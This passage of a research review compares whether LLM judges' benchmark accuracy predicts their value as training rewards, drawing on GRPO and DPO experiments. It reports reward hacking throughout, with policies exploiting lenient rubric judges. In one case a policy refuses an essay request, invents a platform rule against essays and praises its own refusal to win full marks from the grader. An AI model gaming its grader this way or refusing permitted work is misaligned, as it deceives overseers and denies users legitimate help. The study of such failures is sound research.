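The 8B probe gave almost every response full marks, which would leave GRPO little to learn from. But the figures come from only eight groups (32 responses) per judge, so 12.5% is a single group. There are no figures for the 0.6B and 4B probes, so it is unclear whether saturation grew with probe size.

Within-group spread alone doesn't rank the three judges correctly either. The generative judge had about three times the spread of the 1.7B probe, yet its policy scored lower. Even a standard deviation of 0.0005 leaves some differences between scores. If GRPO divided these by the group's standard deviation, as it usually does, saturation hurt training only if the differences were mostly noise.

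The timing is a bigger problem for the explanation, because by step 800 each policy had spent hundreds of updates learning what its judge rewards. Data from step 800 can't show whether the 8B probe gave everything full marks from the start, leaving the policy with a weak signal, or separated responses well at first, until the policy found a way to get full marks without answering well.

Some evidence points to the second possibility, over-optimisation. The 8B probe gave the policy trained on it a mean reward of 1.000, but GPT-4o scored that policy 0.506 on the reserved prompts. The corresponding figures are 0.911 and 0.643 for the 1.7B probe, and 0.706 and 0.594 for the generative judge. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ, but the gap is widest for the 8B probe. Xie and colleagues also show a response from the 8B probe's policy that repeats the text marking the start of an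 assistant's turn, which GPT-4o scored 0. A policy that had merely stopped learning would be less likely to produce such a response.

The classifier may have contributed to the problem. It has one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers in Qwen3-8B's hidden state. If Xie and colleagues trained it on the same 450 responses as the main classifier, it had more weights than training labels, of which there were roughly 3,400. Such a classifier can usually match its training labels perfectly and often becomes overconfident. Xie and colleagues took standard precautions against this, including choosing the version that did best on separate responses, so overfitting is only a possibility. It would explain how the same 8B model could do well on the benchmark, where it had far more training data, and badly as a reward.

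#### Ties in the first 80 steps

Zhang, Li and colleagues measured ties over the first 80 training steps, when the policy had had less time to adapt. They kept the judge model the same and changed only how it gave its verdicts. The table shows three cases in which this change greatly increased the share of *uniform groups*, where all eight responses got the same reward. The final scores come from GPT-OSS-120B and are averages over repeated runs.

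| Judge, policy and subject | Change | Uniform groups | Score on an outside test | Score on held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-1.7B, medicine | No written explanation | 6.2% → 38.8% | 0.261 → 0.262 | 0.321 → 0.323 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, science | All criteria in one call | 2.6% → 33.8% | 0.558 → 0.547 | 0.516 → 0.494 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | All criteria in one call | 4.7% → 25.3% | 0.371 → 0.332 | 0.302 → 0.306 |

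In the medical case, more than a third of the groups gave the policy nothing to learn from, and the result was no worse. In the science cases, three of the four scores fell, by between 0.011 and 0.039. Ties may not have caused all of that loss, because judging every criterion in one call usually made the verdicts less accurate. It also made the 3B judge more lenient, especially on criteria near the start and middle of the rubric.

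These runs suggest that GRPO can still work with a fair number of uniform groups, at least when the remaining groups carry a useful signal. They don't show what happens when nearly every group is uniform, as under the 8B probe at step 800. Tie rates alone are also a risky basis for choosing between two ordinary judges. With the 3B judge, writing the verdict before the explanation led to more ties than the reverse order in all four combinations of policy and subject, yet the resulting policies scored higher on all eight tests.

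### Judges with the same accuracy and different policies

Judges with equal static accuracy should train equally good policies if that accuracy determines the training outcome. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes several judges with nearly equal accuracy, so the policies they trained can be compared. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores. These smaller judges mostly rate general quality from 0 to 9 without a supplied criterion, but one version is given a rubric that the reference judge wrote for the prompt.

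Some judges give a score immediately and others reason first. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained most of the reasoning judges first by *distillation*, in which the judge learns to reproduce the reference judge's reasoning, and then by reinforcement learning. They skipped distillation for some judges and shortened the reasoning for others. Static accuracy here is Krippendorff's alpha on 738 stored examples, where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference judge and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers then used each judge as the reward to train policies with GRPO, starting from up to three language models.

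| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed by the end of training |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | High at the end |
| 8B, long reasoning | 89.3 | High at the end |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Between the short- and long-reasoning judges |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | Fell more severely than with medium reasoning |
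| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Collapsed |

Three judges had static agreement scores of about 86, but the policies trained with them performed quite differently. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, yet its policies scored far worse under the reference judge than those trained with the 4B reasoning judge. A developer choosing between these two by static agreement would have picked the one that worked worse as a training reward.

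Accuracy was more informative among judges of the same kind. For the 8B judges trained with distillation, longer reasoning brought higher agreement and better policy scores. Among the judges that didn't reason, larger ones generally produced a higher peak and a later collapse. The four probes built by Xie and colleagues are also of one kind, but the pattern did not hold at the two largest sizes.

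The high final scores were misleading. Liu, Yu and colleagues read responses from the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to deceive the reference judge. Asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, invented a platform rule against writing essays, and added a note saying that the refusal was correct. The reference judge gave this response 9 out of 9. The policy used the same method in all 100 examples that they inspected, and the method kept working despite several attempts to rewrite the reference judge's instructions.

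The policy also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. So a second judge, which compared pairs of responses instead of scoring them one at a time, also overrated the policy. As a reward for training a useful policy, the 4B reasoning judge failed as badly as the judges whose policies collapsed. Neither its agreement of 85.9 on stored responses nor the reference judge's scores during training revealed this failure.

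The runs also weaken the case for blaming saturation in the experiment by Xie and colleagues. Most of the policies that Liu, Yu and colleagues trained eventually got close to the maximum reward from the judge that trained them, whether the reference judge's scores were collapsing or rising. Near-perfect rewards late in training seem to be a normal result of optimising against a fixed judge for long enough.

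### How much the choice of judge matters

A benchmark is useful for choosing a judge only if judges differ enough in the policies they train. Liu, Harrington and colleagues tested this with five larger, off-the-shelf judges. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave the response a single rating instead of a separate verdict on each criterion. They again used Qwen3-4B-Base as the policy and trained it for 100 steps, with separate runs on medical and science prompts.

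The medical policies answered 3,931 English prompts from HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and GLM-5.3-Flash later regraded most of them. The science test was GPQA Diamond, which has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions. All scores below are percentages.

| Training judge | HealthBench, graded by GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench, graded by GLM-5.3-Flash | 1,000 HealthBench prompts, short answers only | GPQA Diamond, ten answer orders |
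|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 25.7 | – | 26.6 | 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 | 31.0 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.9 | 29.0 | – | 37.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.2 | – | 20.8 | 38.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 | 31.7 | 38.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 | 29.6 | 38.4 |

On the main HealthBench test, the best judge improved the policy by 8.2 points and the worst by 3.9. The 95% intervals extend about one point either way, so the choice of prompts doesn't explain the difference. But as in the study by Xie and colleagues, these intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

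Another experiment by Liu, Harrington and colleagues suggests that this variation could be large. They combined two judges and excluded responses on which the judges disagreed by more than a set threshold. On the 1,000-prompt subset, the policy scored 31.4 with nothing excluded, 27.3 with 2% of responses excluded, 33.0 with 5% and 30.1 with 9%. It's hard to see why a change as minor as excluding 2% of responses would lower the score by four points if training were stable. Four points is roughly the gap between the best and worst single judges.

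The ranking of judges changed with the grader. GPT-4o-mini scored the policy trained with its own rewards as highly as the one trained with DeepSeek's, while GLM-5.3-Flash scored the DeepSeek-trained policy 2.4 points higher. The score of a policy trained with the larger GPT-4o dropped even further when the grader changed, from 33.5 to 28.5. Graders may give higher scores to policies trained with judges from their own model family.

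The limit on answer length changed the ranking even more. On the 1,000-prompt subset, Liu, Harrington and colleagues cut responses off at 1,024 tokens instead of 8,192. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b had learned to write long answers, 97% of which reached 4,000 characters, compared with 4% for the untrained policy. Under the shorter limit, it fell from third of five trained policies to last of the four tested, well below the untrained policy. For those four judges, the rank correlation between the two HealthBench columns graded by GPT-4o-mini is exactly 0, so no static score could predict both.

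The science results are less certain still. On half of the GPQA questions, the policies' average scores over five training seeds ranged from 34.5 to 40.6. DeepSeek's policy scored lowest, although it had been nearly the best on HealthBench. The retest shown in the table used one trained policy per judge and all the questions, each in ten answer orders. There the range narrowed to 2.3 points, and DeepSeek's policy moved up to third. Most of these differences are within the margin of error.

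The choice of judge also matters less when training can change the policy less. Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained policies with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. The policies trained with GPT-4o-mini, with DeepSeek and with a combination of two judges all scored 29.5 on the 1,000-prompt subset. With full training, the same three rewards had produced scores of 29.6, 31.7 and 33.0.

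Other matched comparisons have found that changing the judge makes less difference. *QUBRIC* (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model, a 235-billion-parameter model and a leading proprietary model as judges, keeping the data, starting policy and settings fixed. All three produced policies of comparable quality. In the experiments by Zhang, Li and colleagues, replacing the 3B judge with GPT-OSS-20B raised the weaker policy's scores by an average of 0.019 across four tests, and the stronger policy's by only 0.004. When judges produce such similar results, even choosing between them with a benchmark that ranks them perfectly could make little difference to the policy.

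Liu, Harrington and colleagues don't report static accuracy for their five judges, so their runs can't show whether a benchmark would have identified the best judge for training. In later runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of strong disagreements. In one case, the rubric required the response to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The response argued the opposite, but GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96. A benchmark would count GPT-4o-mini's rating as a serious error, yet on HealthBench both graders scored the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini above those trained with Gemini and Qwen3-235B.

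The best policy came from combining two judges, though not by simply averaging their ratings. Averaging Gemini's and DeepSeek's ratings gave a HealthBench score of 30.7, between the scores from using each judge alone. Excluding the responses on which they strongly disagreed raised it to 34.7. The best version paired DeepSeek with GPT-4o-mini, gave more weight to whichever judge was more confident, and also excluded strong disagreements. It scored 36.4 and still ranked first when GLM-5.3-Flash did the grading. On GPQA Diamond, its lead over the best single judge was too small to be significant. A benchmark that scores judges one at a time could not identify such a pair, because the gain depends on where the two judges disagree.

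## Training runs steered by written principles

Papers that introduce a criterion-following judge often benchmark it, then use it and one or two other judges to train separate policies. Two or three judges are too few to estimate a correlation, but they are enough to check whether the judge with the highest benchmark score also trained the best policy.

SALMON, a 2023 method by Sun, Shen and colleagues, used an early judge of this kind, a reward model steered by explicit instructions. Yu and colleagues note that SALMON's creators released the trained policy but not the reward model or its training data, so nobody can run that judge on a later benchmark. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned a judge to imitate correct verdicts, an approach they compare to SALMON's. It scored 62.3% on RABench, below the 71.3% of the Qwen3-8B model they started from. Their training data differed from SALMON's, so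 this doesn't show that SALMON's judge would also have scored badly.

### RewardAnything and one safety principle

Yu and colleagues trained their main judge, RewardAnything-8B, from Qwen3-8B, then used it to train a policy that also started from Qwen3-8B. They wrote a new principle for the policy's training, separate from the 200 they had used to train and benchmark judges. It ranked several goals that can conflict: refusing harmful requests, not refusing safe ones, and making any refusal gentle, with an alternative for the user. They trained the policy with GRPO on 2,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, without using any stored responses or preference labels. For comparison, they repeated the run with the Skywork reward model that led the safety portion of RM-Bench.

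| Benchmark | RewardAnything-8B | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| RABench, all | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| RABench, safety prompts | 84.4% | 67.6% |
| RABench, principles about tone | 82.2% | 64.5% |
| RM-Bench, safety | 90.2% | 96.0% |
| RM-Bench, average of four domains | 83.1% | 70.2% |

They tested the policies on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 prompts that a model should refuse. The policy trained with RewardAnything refused slightly fewer safe prompts than the untrained policy or the one trained with Skywork. It still refused most unsafe prompts, but more of its refusals were warm and suggested an alternative. On MT-Bench, GPT-4.1 compared the policies' answers in pairs and clearly preferred the RewardAnything policy to both others.

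A developer would therefore have picked the better judge using RABench but the worse one using RM-Bench's safety score. The safety score covers whether a response refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, but much of the policy's improvement was in how it refused. RABench tests tone directly. However, the overall RM-Bench average also favours RewardAnything, so this run doesn't show that a developer needs a criterion-following benchmark to choose correctly.

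The comparison was also an easy test for RABench, because the two judges, RewardAnything and Skywork, were almost 19 points apart. Skywork, a conventional reward model, had little ability to reward a gentle refusal over a blunt one. Another conventional reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, scored 82.6% on RABench's safety prompts, less than two points behind RewardAnything, and 91.8% on the safety portion of RM-Bench. A run with that judge would have been a harder test, as would a run with the original Qwen3-8B, which could also have shown how much of the gain came from giving a language model the principle.

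GPT-4.1 affects several of these results. It helped label RABench, and Yu and colleagues produced RewardAnything's training labels by a similar procedure. A policy trained with RewardAnything may therefore have learned some of GPT-4.1's preferences before GPT-4.1 graded it on MT-Bench. This is less of a problem for the XSTest results, at least for the plain count of refusals.

Raw score variance would have been misleading, because the Skywork model and RewardAnything use different scales and GRPO's normalisation removes that difference. On RABench, the Skywork model's scores had a variance of 123, compared with 1.46 for RewardAnything, which scores from 1 to 5.

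One principle is also a small sample of what a developer might ask for. Yu and colleagues found that RewardAnything's accuracy on the hardest RM-Bench pairs depended on the principle's wording. It scored 82.5% when told to consider only correctness, and notably lower when told to value correctness and length equally. A principle that listed two goals without ranking them could do worse than "Good responses are preferred." The safety principle ranked its goals, which seems to suit this judge. A RABench average over 50 principles might be less informative about a training run that uses a vaguer principle.

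### RLBFF and general quality

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA got the opposite result with PrincipleBench. They trained Qwen3-32B with two judges. One, a generative judge, reads a principle, reasons about the response and answers yes or no. The other, a conventional reward model known as a Bradley-Terry model, receives no principle.

| Test | Generative judge | Bradley-Terry judge | Untrained policy |
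|---|---|---|---|
| *Judge's accuracy* | | | |
| PrincipleBench | 83.8% | 89.5% | – |
| RM-Bench | 86.2% | 78.5% | – |
| JudgeBench | 81.4% | 68.9% | – |
| *Policy's score after training* | | | |
| Arena Hard v2 | 55.6 | 47.5 | 44.0 |
| WildBench | 70.3 | 67.4 | 67.6 |
| MT-Bench | 9.50 | 9.45 | 9.38 |

A developer choosing by PrincipleBench would have picked the Bradley-Terry judge, which hardly improved the policy. The policy trained with the generative judge scored eight points higher on Arena Hard v2. The 95% intervals for both policies extend less than two points either way, so the choice of prompts doesn't explain the gap. The generative judge's policy also scored higher in all five WildBench categories, which range from creative writing to coding. As in most of these comparisons, each judge was used in only one training run.

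The difference on PrincipleBench is probably real too. With 487 samples, it is about 2.6 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent. The benchmark's rule that a judge must be right in both orders of the responses doesn't explain the difference, because both judges score one response at a time.

Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning judges focus on correctness and give less weight to qualities like clarity and repetition. The score breakdown doesn't fit this explanation well. The two judges tied on clarity, at 84.4%, and the generative judge did worse on factual accuracy, at 84.0% against 91.5%. Its largest deficit was on science and mathematics prompts (70.8% against 87.5%), where a focus on correctness should have helped. PrincipleBench and the two correctness benchmarks seem to rank the judges differently even on recognising correct answers.

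#### What else differed between the judges

The generative judge started from Qwen3-32B, the same model as the policy. Wang and colleagues built their one-token judges, including the Bradley-Terry model, on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, policies trained with reward models from a different lineage than their own were worse than expected from the reward models' benchmark scores. The generative judge also reasoned before scoring and used the principle attached to each prompt. Any of these differences could have produced the better policy.

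The way a judge turns its verdict into a reward can also matter. If p is the probability of "Yes", the generative judge's reward is approximately log p − log(1 − p). This reward ranks responses in the same order as p, so accuracy on PrincipleBench is the same, but it changes how much weight GRPO gives each response. Wang and colleagues simulated groups of 16 responses and measured each response's average weight in the update, where 1 is the group's average.

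| Reward | p below 0.01 | p from 0.1 to 0.9 | p above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log p − log(1 − p) | 3.38 | 0.73 | 3.34 |
| p | 1.88 | 0.83 | 1.86 |
| 1 with probability p, otherwise 0 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The log form gives most weight to responses on which the judge is nearly certain. This helps if the judge is usually right when it is nearly certain, but if it isn't, its confident mistakes do more harm. PrincipleBench counts a confident mistake the same as one made by a narrow margin.

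#### Whether correctness benchmarks are better predictors

RM-Bench and JudgeBench ranked the two judges correctly, as Wang and colleagues expected of correctness benchmarks. But their only test was this pair of judges, and in the RewardBench 2 experiment, higher RM-Bench scores were associated with worse policies among the better reward models.

The two kinds of benchmark also overlap. Wang and colleagues gave their judges a principle for each part of RM-Bench and JudgeBench, such as "correctness of answer" for mathematics, so those scores partly reflect how well the judge uses a principle. For JudgeBench's reasoning questions the principle was "ethical compliance", which looks more like a setting found by trial and error than a description of the task. When they gave their fast, one-token judge the same accuracy principle throughout, its JudgeBench score fell from 76.3% to 70.9%, only two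 points above the Bradley-Terry judge. They don't report this check for the generative judge, though its 12.5-point lead is probably too large for the change to erase.

The fast judge had the highest PrincipleBench score, 91.6%, and also improved a policy, but this result doesn't help compare the judges because Wang and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct instead of Qwen3-32B, and no other judge trained that policy. Llama's Arena Hard v2 score rose from 5.7 to 11.9, a smaller gain than Qwen3-32B made with the generative judge. Its WildBench score rose by 6.7 points, compared with 2.8 for Qwen3-32B. Llama, the weaker policy, had more room to improve on some tests and may have lacked the ability to improve on others.

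Training Qwen3-32B with the fast judge would have been much more informative. From best to worst, PrincipleBench ranks the three judges fast, Bradley-Terry, generative, while RM-Bench and JudgeBench rank them generative, fast, Bradley-Terry. The existing runs already contradict PrincipleBench's ordering of the Bradley-Terry and generative judges, and a run with the fast judge would have tested the other two pairs.

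### Following the criterion or being better in general

The two papers may be consistent if a criterion-following score predicts whether the policy will satisfy a stated criterion, but not whether it will be better in general. Yu and colleagues mostly tested whether the policy followed their principle, and the judge that scored higher on RABench worked better as a reward. In Wang and colleagues' tests of general quality, the judge with the higher PrincipleBench score worked worse.

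The papers don't test this idea, though it is plausible. Wang and colleagues never measured how often their trained policies satisfied the principles. If the generative judge's policy also satisfied them more often, PrincipleBench would have failed to predict even the outcome it is meant to measure. However, the policy trained with RewardAnything also won on MT-Bench, a test of general quality, so the judge that scored higher on RABench produced the better policy on both kinds of outcome.

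Several other rules fit the two cases at least as well.

| Rule for choosing the judge | RewardAnything or Skywork | Generative or Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score on the paper's criterion-following benchmark | Right | Wrong |
| Higher RM-Bench safety score | Wrong | Right |
| Higher overall RM-Bench score | Right | Right |
| Same base model as the policy | Right | Right |
| Reasons before scoring | Right | Right |
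| Trained to apply a supplied principle | Right | Right |

Four of these rules pick the winner in both cases, but tossing a coin would also do that a quarter of the time. With only two cases and this many candidate rules, a perfect record is weak evidence. Other experiments also count against the rule about reasoning. In those by Liu, Yu and colleagues, a policy trained with a reasoning judge got high scores by deceiving the reference judge.

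The size of the score gap between judges may matter too. The two judges compared on RABench differed by 19 points, while the pair compared on PrincipleBench differed by less than six. A benchmark could be reliable only for large differences, whichever outcome the developer cares about.

RABench and PrincipleBench also do not measure the same ability. RewardAnything-8B beat all three conventional reward models on RABench, but when Wang and colleagues ran it on PrincipleBench, it scored 73.5%, well below the 87.5% to 91.6% scored by the four conventional and one-token judges. Part of the reason is that RewardAnything compares responses side by side, so it has to be right in both orders. On JudgeBench, it chose correctly 77.1% of the time when the better response came first and 65.1% when it came second. It is also easier to do well on PrincipleBench than on RABench by preferring generally good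 answers. A developer choosing between RewardAnything and a conventional reward model could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the benchmark, though both are meant to test principle-following.

### Judges that write their own rubrics

Two papers with several authors in common provide further pairs of judges, though these judges write their own rubrics before applying them. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues had a language model compare a preferred response with a rejected one and write criteria that explain the preference. They kept a rubric only if a judge using it picked the preferred response, then fine-tuned two Qwen3-8B models on the results, one to write rubrics and one to apply them. They called the two models together Rubric-RM. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues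 (2026) added reinforcement learning that improves the judge and the rubric writer in turn, and called the result Rubric-ARM.

Both papers score judges by their average agreement with preference labels on a mix of benchmarks, many of which test instruction following. A high score requires a good rubric as well as accurate verdicts, so the average doesn't measure criterion-following alone. Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 and Rubric-RM 70.1.

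Xu and colleagues compared the two as sources of training data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The policy writes two responses to a prompt, the judge chooses one, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. Iterative DPO repeats these steps with the updated policy.

| Test of the policy | Untrained | Rubric-RM, DPO | Rubric-ARM, DPO | Rubric-RM, iterative | Rubric-ARM, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
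| IFEval | 77.3 | 79.5 | 80.4 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
| InfoBench | 78.1 | 83.0 | 83.7 | 83.3 | 85.0 |
| IFBench | 28.2 | 33.7 | 35.0 | 33.7 | 35.4 |
| Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, average | 41.0 | 48.6 | 51.7 | 51.3 | 53.4 |
| WildBench | 48.7 | 53.6 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.7 |
| Creative writing | 37.4 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 39.3 |

The judge with the higher average trained the better policy in all 12 comparisons, although the difference on WildBench after one round of DPO was only 0.1. The first three tests measure instruction following, and the last three measure broader quality. Rubric-ARM's advantage is about the same on both groups, which doesn't support the idea that judge scores mainly predict whether a policy follows criteria. But the judge score is itself a mixture, so it isn't well suited to testing that idea.

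Some of these differences may come from the training settings. Xu and colleagues took several of the one-round results for Rubric-RM from the earlier paper, *OpenRubrics*. *OpenRubrics* lists a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 8 × 10⁻⁷ for Rubric-ARM, and a different weight for ordinary fine-tuning during DPO. The policy trained with Rubric-RM also has two published IFBench scores, 30.3 in *OpenRubrics* and 33.7 in the later paper, and the gap between them is larger than Rubric-ARM's lead on the same test.

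#### A comparison with GRPO

Xu and colleagues also trained the policy with GRPO, using as the judge either Rubric-ARM or RM-R1, a family of judges that reason before choosing between two responses. For each prompt, the policy writes one response by always taking the most likely next token, then samples six more. The judge compares each sample with that first response twice, once in each order. A sample gets a reward of 1 if it wins both times, 0.5 if it wins once and 0 if it loses both times.

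With six samples and only three possible rewards, ties are unavoidable. A judge that always prefers whichever response comes first would give every sample 0.5, leaving the policy nothing to learn from. Across six benchmarks, reordering the responses changed Rubric-ARM's accuracy by an average of 1.3 points, compared with 4.6 and 6.2 for the two 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1. This difference could matter a good deal with this kind of reward, but an average benchmark score doesn't show it.

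The policy trained with Rubric-ARM averaged 55.4 on instruction-following and preference tests, against 52.3 for the one trained with RM-R1 and 46.8 for the untrained policy. Rubric-ARM also had a higher average as a judge than every version of RM-R1 that Xu and colleagues benchmarked, up to 32 billion parameters. A developer who chose between the two by their judge scores would therefore have made the better choice here too. Both judges came from the same broad family of models as the policy.

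#### Medical answers and a rival of a different kind

The judge's test and the policy's test match more closely when both use HealthBench. A version of Rubric-RM fine-tuned on science data scored 68.3 as a judge on HealthBench, while the two 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 scored 55.4 and 66.9. Liu, Xu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO and tested it on HealthBench, where it scored 23.8 with Rubric-RM as the judge, 22.7 with RM-R1-7B and 21.6 before training. They don't specify which version of RM-R1-7B they used, so the gap between the two judges' scores could be either 12.9 points or 1.4.

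JudgeLRM-7B would have been a better comparison. It scored 69.9 as a judge on HealthBench, slightly above Rubric-RM, but averaged only 53.8 on the general benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for Rubric-RM. Liu, Xu and colleagues didn't train a policy with JudgeLRM-7B, but doing so could have shown whether the medical score or the general average better predicts how well a judge works as a reward for a medical policy.

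Their results give some support for separating instruction following from general quality. IFEval uses a program to check whether responses obey constraints such as a word limit, so the score doesn't depend on a judge's taste. DPO with a Skywork reward model lowered the policy's IFEval score from 77.3 to 76.0, while DPO with Rubric-RM raised it to 79.5. The results for general quality were mixed. The Skywork policy scored higher on Arena-Hard (55.1 against 52.9) and marginally higher on length-corrected AlpacaEval. The Rubric-RM policy scored higher on style-corrected Arena-Hard and uncorrected AlpacaEval.

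One would expect this if a judge that applies explicit criteria mainly teaches a policy to meet explicit constraints. But the Skywork results come from an earlier paper, whose training settings may have differed, and neither paper reports Skywork's average on the same set of judge benchmarks. The results therefore compare two kinds of judge rather than a high and a low benchmark score.

### The new judge always wins

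Across these papers, the judge with the higher criterion-following or rubric-based score was also the better training reward in four of the five main comparisons, with RLBFF as the exception. In all five, the better training reward was the judge that the paper introduced. Researchers select the rivals, usually spend more effort tuning their own method, and have less reason to publish a training run that their new judge loses. A benchmark designed alongside a judge also tends to favor what that judge does well. Agreement between the benchmark and the training run in such a paper is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark predicts training results. The RLBFF result deserves more weight because Wang and colleagues published a benchmark on which their own judge scored behind a rival that it beat in training.

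## What happens to a judge's reliability as training proceeds

A benchmark run before training measures a judge's reliability only at the start, but the responses the judge has to score change as the policy trains. To track its reliability during training, researchers save the policy at regular intervals and have both the training judge and a reference judge score the policy's responses to held-out prompts.

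### How far the two scores separate

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between the training judge and a reference judge in two ways. The *proxy–gold gap* is the training judge's score minus the reference judge's score for the same responses. The *overclaim fraction* is the share of criteria that the training judge accepts but the reference judge rejects. Wrongful rejections by the training judge reduce the gap but don't change the overclaim fraction.

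One study trained Qwen3 policies with GRPO on medical and science rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored the policy's responses to new prompts, which had different rubrics from the training prompts. The medical prompts came from the hard subset of HealthBench and the science prompts from ResearchQA.

Claude's and GPT-4o-mini's scores for the 8-billion-parameter medical policy both rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising, to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On science, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

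The reliability of the judge, GPT-4o-mini, also depended on which policy it was scoring. Between steps 400 and 600, the average overclaim fraction on medical prompts was 40.4% for the 8-billion-parameter policy, 47.1% for a 4-billion-parameter one and 57.6% for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. A single benchmark score for the judge would not reflect these differences.

In short runs, the training judge's scores and an independent judge's scores may stay closer together. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a gain of 0.039 under the training judge after 25 steps, and 0.023 under an independent judge. The second figure comes from freshly sampled responses to just 81 prompts, so the difference could be due to chance.

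### Whether a more accurate judge holds up longer

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping the other settings identical. Their reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, they compared each judge's verdicts with the panel's majority vote on responses from the untrained policy. These responses should be more relevant than the stored ones in a typical benchmark.

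The *exploitation rate*, measured every 25 steps during training, is the weighted share of the training judge's newly accepted criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Wrong acceptances, as a share of all verdicts | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
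| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The more accurate judge did better in both subjects. The static figures also give a fair idea of where the medical exploitation rates began. According to the panel, the untrained policy satisfied about 29% of the medical criteria. At the measured error rates, this means roughly 31% of GPT-4o-mini's acceptances were wrong before training, compared with 16% of GPT-OSS-120B's. Overall agreement shows a smaller gap between the judges because most verdicts are correct rejections. But the rise in GPT-4o-mini's rate to 65%, while GPT-OSS-120B's stayed level, could not have been predicted from the static figures.

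The rise in wrong credits is also better evidence of exploitation than their level, because some would appear even without training. A noisy judge can reject a criterion for one response and then wrongly accept it for a similar one.

GPT-4o-mini's agreement with reference judges seems to fall a long way over a full training run. At step 600 of the medical run by Yang and colleagues, it accepted 87.7% of the positively weighted criteria while Claude accepted 48.7%, and the two judges agreed on only 56% of verdicts. The drop from 83% to 56% is only a rough indication, because the two figures come from different papers with different policies, rubrics and reference judges.

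The benefit of the stronger judge took time to appear. On 1,000 HealthBench prompts graded by GPT-4.1, both of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policies scored 0.245 after 50 steps, up from 0.214, so a 50-step trial would have shown no difference between the judges. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. Each figure comes from a single training run.

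Using a larger policy didn't make the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, more reliable. With 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies, its exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel gave the larger policies higher scores.

#### The errors that training exploits

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to classify 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. In 36.0% of them, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 34.6%, the judge treated something implied or missing as if the response had stated it. In the other 29.4%, it accepted a related idea, or a mention of the general topic, in place of the specific claim.

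In an example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and the rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. So in these runs, the policy mostly made existing types of error more common. A benchmark built before training could include all of these types, but it couldn't measure how often a trained policy would trigger them.

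#### A test with an answer key

Two judges are too few to establish a trend. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested more judges on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. Each judge saw a problem and a solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. This single criterion is simpler than most rubric items, but the answer key removes the need for a reference judge.

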